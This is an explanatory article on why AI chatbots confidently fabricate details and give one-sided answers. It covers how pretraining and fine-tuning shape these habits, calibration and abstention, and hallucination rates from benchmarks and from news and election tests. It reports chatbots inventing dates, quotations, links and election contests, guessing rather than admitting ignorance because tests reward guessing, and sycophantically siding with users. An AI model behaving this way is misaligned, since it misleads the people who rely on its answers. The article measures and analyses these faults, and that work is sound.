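# Confident fabrication and one-sided answers in AI chatbots, and how fine-tuning shapes them

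## How chatbots are trained and what calibration means

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Today's widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. These chatbots answer factual questions fluently, but they sometimes invent a specific detail and state it as fact with no sign of doubt, which is confident fabrication. They also sometimes give one-sided answers, treating a question on which informed people disagree as though nobody disputed it.

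In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The only correct answer is a date in autumn, so all three were wrong.

Who made the first powered flight is a different sort of question. The usual answer is the Wright brothers, who flew in North Carolina in December 1903. Many Brazilians credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, who flew in Paris in 1906. His supporters stress that his aircraft took off on its own wheels, without the launching rail the Wrights used. These facts are not obscure, and the dispute is largely about what should count as a flight. A chatbot that names only the Wrights has not invented anything, but it does not tell the reader about the dispute.

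Guessing, sounding certain and taking a side are therefore separate behaviours, and a stage of training can change one of them without the others.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage:

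p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Developers call this stage pretraining, and its product is a base model. The system writes by drawing a token from the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The draw is usually partly random, so the same question can produce three different birthdays. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is almost certain to come next, but if the training text never gave his birthday, the probability spreads over many dates with nothing to favour one over another. Whichever date is drawn looks like a fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast such one-off details with grammar and spelling, where the same patterns recur throughout the training text and errors are rare.

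A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), early base models had no explicit interface for following instructions. Fine-tuning, which many papers call post-training, covers everything developers then do to turn the base model into a chatbot.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The model still learns to predict text, but the text now consists of prompts paired with example answers, which it learns to imitate. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts. Datasets have since grown much larger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of the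 open model Olmo 3, lists 2.1 million supervised examples. The training objective rewards a close match to the example answer, whether or not the model already has the knowledge behind it.

Preference tuning relies on people comparing answers, which is much quicker than writing good ones. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted, the researchers gave priority to helpfulness in the training data and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A preference pair records which answer a labeller liked better but not the reason, and a labeller who can't check a birthday may well prefer a date to an admission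 of ignorance.

People cannot rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score s. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to preferences through the logistic function σ:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

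Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible. The fit is loose in practice. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time.

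In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. On its own, this process would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for the best solution, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(s/β), where s is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

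Under that formula, a majority preference among labellers can become near-uniform behaviour in the model. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 60% to an answer naming only the Wrights and 40% to an answer describing the dispute, and that the first scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds in favour of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1, or 92%, even though a one-point lead means that only 73% of labellers' judgements favour it. A smaller β strengthens the effect. Real training only approximates this solution, but it pushes the model in the same direction. This happens whether the answers labellers prefer are true or false, balanced or one-sided.

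Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each preference pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. It makes the largest changes on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *Alignment Pretraining* used 150,000 such pairs, far fewer than its supervised examples.

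The last stage in many recent training recipes is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program scores the model's answers without using human preferences. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of one or zero. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant way of fine-tuning reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. According to *MInTRL* (2026), developers have extended it to models that use tools over many steps. It generally supplements the earlier stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the same order for a later model in the family.

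A developer with a reliable list of dates could mark answers about birthdays this way. To mark the first-flight question, somebody would have to enter one name as the correct answer, which would mean deciding the dispute before training began.

### Calibration and abstention

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition: a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that has 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it is still wrong 30% of the time.

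A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer, by a figure it states when asked, such as "I am 80% sure", or by how it words the answer, including hedges and refusals. These measures can differ, since a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and still word every answer with the same assurance. Chatbot users normally see only the words, so the measure that matters to them is worded confidence, meaning how sure the answer sounds.

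The commonest measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Take ten answers in two groups.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
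|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 6 | 90% | 3 of 6, or 50% | 40 points | 0.6 × 40 = 24 |
| Lower confidence | 4 | 60% | 3 of 4, or 75% | 15 points | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |

The expected calibration error is 24 + 6 = 30 percentage points, or 0.30. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the first group's overconfidence and the second group's underconfidence do not cancel. Comparing overall confidence (78%) with overall accuracy (60%) would show a gap of only 18 points.

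One weakness of this measure is that it changes with how the tester groups the answers. A model can also bring it to zero without being useful. For example, if this model had given 60% confidence to all ten answers, its error would be zero, but a reader couldn't tell which four to distrust. The calculation also requires marking every answer right or wrong, which is easy for a birthday but not for the first flight, where people dispute the right answer. A good calibration score is therefore no evidence that a model treats contested questions fairly.

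Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning tends to make them less so. Developers rarely publish calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores.

Abstention means saying "I don't know", or otherwise declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Whether to abstain depends on the chance of being right and the penalty for being wrong. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and an abstention scores zero, answering scores better on average than abstaining only above 75% confidence. This rule works only if the confidence can be trusted. Suppose the model in the table declined whenever its confidence fell below 80%. It would withhold the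 four answers that were mostly right and give the six that were right half the time, so the accuracy of the answers it gave would drop from 60% to 50%.

A model that lacks the date should abstain on the birthday question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the uncertainty lies in the question itself, which they say includes questions with several valid answers. That seems wrong for a dispute like the one over the first flight, where a model that has the rival accounts can give them, and "I don't know" would withhold what the reader needs.

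### The model and the product

People use a chatbot's model through a product built around it. The company that runs the chatbot puts hidden system instructions ahead of the user's message, and these instructions may govern tone, length and the handling of sensitive subjects. The product may also search the web and pass the results to the model, store facts about the user from earlier conversations, route a question to one of several models, or filter the output. Each of these can alter a factual answer. With search, the birthday question tests whether the model finds and reads the right page rather than what it absorbed in training. A stored record of a user's nationality could conceivably bias an answer about Santos-Dumont.

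But researchers mostly test models through an API, a programming interface that takes text from a developer's code and returns the model's output without most of these additions. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chat page. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks through each, five times. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated runs matched on whether a question was answered correctly 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat page.

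Some of the gaps within those averages are large. On a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode got 63% right through the API and 53% in the chat interface. Another test measured sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to want. It presented personal quarrels first from one side and then from the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the storyteller both times in 27% of cases through the API and 56% in the chat interface. In a few comparisons, the chat interface did better than the API.

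The cause is hard to identify. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the system instructions to their API requests, the consistency of the answers fell to about the level of the chat interface, but the accuracy gap barely changed. They could not confirm that the companies serve exactly the same model through the API and the chat interface. They also turned off memory and disabled web search or, for Gemini, instructed the model not to use it. Their figures therefore leave out the effects of two of the features most likely to change the factual answers an ordinary user gets.

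A model can also behave worse through the API than in the chat interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) scored chatbot conversations on eight kinds of good and bad behaviour, and found that the bad kinds were nearly twice as intense in ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the chat interface. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. API tests can show what a stage of training did to a model, but measuring how often the public encounters a fault requires testing the product itself.

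## What counts as confident fabrication, and how common it is

A chatbot's answer contains a confident fabrication when it states a specific detail, such as a date, name, figure, quotation or link, without expressing doubt, even though nothing the model learned in training or retrieved for the answer supports that detail over the alternatives. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are clear cases.

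The second condition is the hard one to check, because outsiders rarely know what text a model learned from and have to infer it. A model that gives a different date each time it is asked probably never learned the date, whereas one that repeats a wrong date may have picked up the mistake in training. When a chatbot has searched the web, a tester can open the pages it cites to see whether they support its answer. Plausibility does not count as support, because any other date would be as plausible a birthday as 15 June.

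The more familiar term, hallucination, is broader than fabrication. Some researchers use it for any false statement that a model presents as fact, and others for any departure from a text the model was given. Both uses include errors whose causes and remedies differ from those of fabrication.

### Errors that are not fabrications

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, catalogues such faults in chatbots' answers about the news. One example fits the definition of fabrication well. When asked about bird flu, ChatGPT named Shropshire and parts of Dorset as regions with prevention zones where poultry had to stay indoors. The zones actually covered all of England, Scotland and Wales, and places such as Shropshire had no order at the time to keep birds indoors. The BBC article ChatGPT cited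 did not contain the statement.

An outdated answer is different because a source does support it. Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. This matched its source, a 2023 news story, but Sweden joined in 2024. In other cases the source is sound but the model misstates it. Gemini's answer said American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop the fentanyl trade.

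A chatbot can also repeat a false claim it found rather than invent one. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a *Washington Post* investigation (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), traced one of ChatGPT's errors to a small website that had put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated, so a model may have invented the detail before ChatGPT copied it. A fabrication published online can become a source for later chatbot answers.

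Lying ordinarily means asserting what one believes to be false in order to deceive. A model that never learned Kalai's birthday has no true date to conceal. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that a better word is "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On their view, a language model is indifferent to truth in everything it writes, and its correct statements are correct by accident. Because this description covers right and wrong answers alike, it doesn't distinguish the fabricated birthday from a date the model has seen a thousand times.

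### Borderline cases

If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right date, its answer would still have been a fabrication, because none of the three conditions requires the answer to be false. The model would have had no better basis for that date than for any other, and the reader would have had no more reason to trust it. Yet nearly every test counts a lucky guess as correct, and the toolkit's own definition of a fabricated fact requires the statement to be inaccurate. The difference hardly matters for birthdays, since a blind guess is right about once in 365 attempts, but on a yes-or-no question it would be right half the time.

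"I'm not certain, but it may be 3 July" fails the third condition because it warns the reader, even though the date is still invented. A weaker hedge such as "probably 3 July" is harder to classify. It admits some doubt but suggests better than even odds for a guess that has almost no chance of being right, so it is better treated as a fabrication with a misleading hedge than as an honest expression of doubt. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is even less useful, because it applies equally to every sentence and doesn't show which one is invented.

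An answer can also be right in substance and still contain a fabrication. When asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists. Even if the answer correctly said that Türkiye was outside the EU, the link would still be fabricated, and a reader who followed it to check the answer would find nothing. The definition therefore applies to individual details, and a long answer may contain one fabrication among twenty sound statements.

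Quotations can be similarly hard to classify. When Perplexity explained a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, it gave quotations from the Unite union and the city council that do not appear in the articles it cited. It also quoted Unite's general secretary, keeping the sense of what she had told the BBC but replacing most of the words. Readers expect exact wording inside quotation marks, so the substituted words are invented even though they keep her meaning. ChatGPT also misquoted a remark by Justin Trudeau as "stupid trade war", but it probably copied the error from news outlets that had already shortened what he said.

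### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

The most current figures on how often models guess come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each is meant to have a single short answer that only an expert could give. The models have no web search. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

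A second model then sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a reliable table counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

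The denominator counts only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and the rate is the share of those to which it gave a wrong answer. Two imaginary models, neither of which gives any partly correct answers, show how this works.

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 40 |
| Wrong | 37 | 3 |
| Not attempted | 6 | 57 |
| Hallucination rate | 37 of 43, or 86% | 3 of 60, or 5% |
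| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 37% | 3% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 37 of 94, or 39% | 3 of 43, or 7% |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but it almost never responds that it doesn't know. A rate of 86% is easy to misread as meaning that 86% of its answers are wrong.

A low hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee that the answers a model does give are reliable. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers in total because it often declined to answer. When the models did answer, about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong, leaving aside partly correct answers.

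In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test. On the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon. The company published the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 in an October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in a November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

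| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The benchmark's main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Carbon led with 54, and Opus 5.5 came second with 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly, more than three times as many errors as Carbon. Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but it was not among the top three scores, the lowest of which was 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Like Model B, with its 5% rate, Argon kept its rate low while abstaining often.

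In an earlier snapshot of the leaderboard, when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. The questions have changed since then, so the fall to 4% is not an exact measure of progress. Models probably did not get their scores by memorising the public questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between the main scores on public and private questions.

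These rates are only a proxy for fabrication. A model that repeats a mistake from its training text gets the same mark as one that invents a number. "Not attempted" applies only when a model gives no answer, so a wrong answer with a warning still counts as incorrect, and a lucky guess counts as correct. The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask, and a product with web search could look up many of the answers. But the instruction to abstain when unsure makes the test easier than ordinary use, where people seldom ask for this.

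The range from 4% to 59% poses a problem for the view that all models are indifferent to truth. Argon withholds nearly all the answers it would get wrong while still giving many correct ones, so something in it must track whether its answers are likely to be true. Defenders of the "bullshit" account can reply that declining to answer is one more learned pattern of text. Sensitivity to its own likely errors is what matters to someone reading a model's answers, but a benchmark cannot settle whether that sensitivity amounts to concern for truth.

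### Tests on news and elections

Five other tests used questions much closer to those an ordinary user might ask. Errors were frequent in all five, but only some were fabrications.

In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first five months of results from a test it began in February. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, then asked it again after publication. They listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, five of which repeated earlier errors. Many entries cover several models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

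Of the 33 errors from before publication, 27 concern images or video. Typically, a model accepted an AI-generated picture as real or attributed footage to the wrong event. These answers misidentified the material, but most didn't invent any details. Some did include details that seem invented. For example, ChatGPT matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT fabricated this source unless a web page had made the same mistake. One Gemini model seems to have copied its error from other sites. It falsely said King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and it linked to fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks.

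The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. A confident verdict on an image or video the model could not access is arguably worse than a misidentification, but the test does not distinguish the two. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims in its own retest. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had published its corrections, which several models had already used to fix their answers.

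The EBU's larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), did produce rates. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes giving no source at all. Inaccuracy affected 20%, so the 45% figure is not an error rate, though it is sometimes taken for one.

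Even the 20% is well above the rate of fabrication, because it also counts outdated statements, misread sources, muddled chronology and faulty logic. Outdated information was one of the most common problems, according to the study. In late May 2025, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

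Quotations allow a closer estimate. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. In total, about 126 answers, or under 5% of all those rated, had altered, misattributed or invented quotations. The chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, so they hardly ever abstained when they didn't know the answer. These results are from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash.

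Questions about how to vote usually have a definite answer, which makes them easier to mark. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven chatbots and AI search services, done before the American midterm elections for Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers based the wording of their questions on Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting got at least one stated fact wrong or gave outdated information, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

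The study does not separate outdated facts from invented ones within the 13.9%. An outdated registration deadline is as bad for the voter as an invented one, but only the invented one is a fabrication. NPR covered the study in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. It reported Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web.

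States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) gave somewhat lower figures on the same subject. Users in six swing states submitted nearly a thousand chatbot answers over two rounds of tests. In the 2025 round, according to CyberScoop, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of those from Google's AI contained verifiable factual errors. The questions included how to register and who was running, so these rates combine errors about candidates with errors about polling places.

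For the *Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, covering an address in every county in the United States. Of these guides, 48% did not name the congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one.

Several of the examples look like fabrications. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. Claude introduced a list for Wyoming with "Here's what I can confirm" and then presented Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as opponents for the Senate. Both are real politicians, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. If no source paired them, Claude made up the contest. Google's AI Mode, by contrast, seems only to have given an outdated answer when it said Steny Hoyer was defending his seat in Maryland, since he had announced his retirement months earlier.

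The *Post* traced some of the errors to other websites, many of them apparently written by AI. Those errors don't meet the second condition, even if the wording was confident. Most guides included a warning that they might be wrong or a pointer to official tools, but often below hundreds of words of apparently firm information. A voter can't tell from a warning there that the Senate race is the doubtful part.

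### Several rates from one test

The voter-guide figures also show how much an error rate depends on its definition, since at least four different rates can be calculated from them. Out of every 100 guides, 48 named no district, about 40.6 named the right one and about 11.4 named the wrong one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) ran under a line announcing "A nearly 48-percent error rate", but that figure is the share of guides that left the district out. Leaving it out is a serious failing in a voter guide, but it is not a false statement, let alone a fabricated one.

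| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong districts, among all guides | 11.4 of 100 | 11% |
| Wrong districts, among guides without the right one (the AA-Omniscience formula) | 11.4 of 59.4 | 19% |
| Wrong districts, among guides that named one | 11.4 of 52 | 22% |
| Wrong or missing districts, among all guides | 59.4 of 100 | 59% |

Whether a tester counts omissions as failures can also change the ranking. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named none. They would rank at the top if only false statements counted, but would score much worse if omissions did too.

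The tests would not be comparable even if they all used the same formula. In the voting study, one wrong date can make a whole answer count as wrong, whereas the *Post*'s 22% concerns a single item in a guide that may contain dozens. The EBU's journalists rated how serious a problem was, while Artificial Analysis compares short answers with an answer key. Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people, which makes errors more likely than in a sample of everyday questions. The tests also covered different models, with different access to the web. The EBU's 20% and the voting study's 13.9% are therefore not evidence that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026.

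None of these figures measures how often chatbots confidently fabricate details. To measure that, testers would have to check whether each wrong detail appears in the pages the chatbot retrieved, ask the question again to see whether the detail stays the same, and record whether the answer expressed any doubt about it. The *Post* checked the sources of only some of the errors it found, and often traced them to another website.

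## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Researchers have traced such guesses to three parts of a model's development. Pretraining gives the base model a tendency to fill gaps with plausible text. Supervised fine-tuning can then train it to state answers it has no basis for. Finally, the tests developers use to compare models usually give no credit for declining to answer. The claim about pretraining rests on a mathematical proof, the claim about fine-tuning on experiments with fairly small models, and the claim about tests mostly on an argument about incentives.

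### Pretraining and the difficulty of telling true from false

False statements in the training text can lead to false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if all of that text were true. They show that a model that can't reliably recognise valid statements will also fail to produce them reliably.

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. All the training text comes from the valid group. The proof then sets up a hypothetical test in which the task is to label statements as valid or as errors. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random.

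Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the collection contains E errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise to label it an error. With V for the number of valid statements, the theorem is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the sorting test it gets wrong. V/E is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single point. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and those statements' share of the training source.

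The factor of two arises because half of the sorting test consists of errors. Suppose the model labels as errors some valid statements that make up 30% of the training source. Those statements make up only 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, it also puts 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/E. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to false statements, and this is nearly twice the 15% of the test that the model misclassified. Similarly, any false statement that the model labels valid is at least twice as likely to appear in its output as in the test.

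The bound can come close to the actual error rate, as it does for birthdays missing from the training data. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each person. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. This classifies the false dates correctly but not the true one, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

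The theorem is only useful if δ is small, and pretraining tends to shrink it. If the model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce the excess. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than a low expected calibration error, because only one total has to match the training data. A model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it, even if it had learned nothing from that data.

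The theorem is consistent with the existence of models that never make errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives three examples. A model that always answers "I don't know" is badly calibrated because that answer is rare in its training text. Its δ is therefore close to one, which cancels the rest of the bound. The other two models, a perfect copy of the training source and a model that picks at random from all valid statements, are calibrated. But both separate valid statements from errors almost perfectly, so the misclassification rate is close to zero. A model trained on a limited amount of text can separate them this well only where the text, or some pattern in it, reveals which statements are true.

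### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which anyone with the training text could count. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many facts are missing from it, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a training text in which many birthdays appear only once probably omits many others. The model won't necessarily get the birthdays that appear once wrong, since it may have memorised them all.

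When the training text omits a person's birthday, the trained model cannot depend on the true date, so the proof treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training. The model does no better than a coin toss on such people in the sorting test, and doubling its 50% misclassification rate gives the full share of unseen facts.

The exact theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and subtracts three terms from the share of one-off facts. One is δ. Another is 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, which comes to about half a percentage point for birthdays. The third depends on the number of training examples, N:

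(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

This is about 12 percentage points for a million examples, but half a point for a billion. If 20% of the facts are one-off and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound can't be much higher, by describing a calibrated model whose error rate stays close to it. That model memorises every answer in its training text. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This example helps explain why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. Such text records what its writers did not know, so a model that imitates it will abstain about as often as they did, whether or not it has seen the answer.

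The result assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact has only one wording, and that questions come up as often as the training text mentions their subjects. If the answers follow a pattern, a model may infer some that were not in its training text, so its error rate can fall below the share of facts that appear there only once. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains mistakes, when facts can be worded in several ways, or when the questions differ from the training text. A chatbot whose users asked only about celebrities would presumably make fewer errors.

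A low share of one-off facts does not guarantee a low error rate either. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned many times, on publishers' pages, CVs and reference lists, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such details less reliably than a database does. Other errors come from the model's design. A model that predicts each word only from the previous two has the same input, "out of", whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it will get at least half of such sentences wrong however much text it learns from.

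According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments published by Miao and Kearns in 2026 largely confirm the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and errors. But the theorem applies to base models and does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished chatbot. In a 2025 post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and that this may even be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answers are to be right. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of Kalai's, said in a talk on their work that later training could in principle bring the fabrication rate down to zero.

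### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

People or other models write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so some of these answers contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. By 2023, several researchers, including John Schulman of OpenAI, had suggested that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked it each one with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was true of 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different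 shares of unknown facts.

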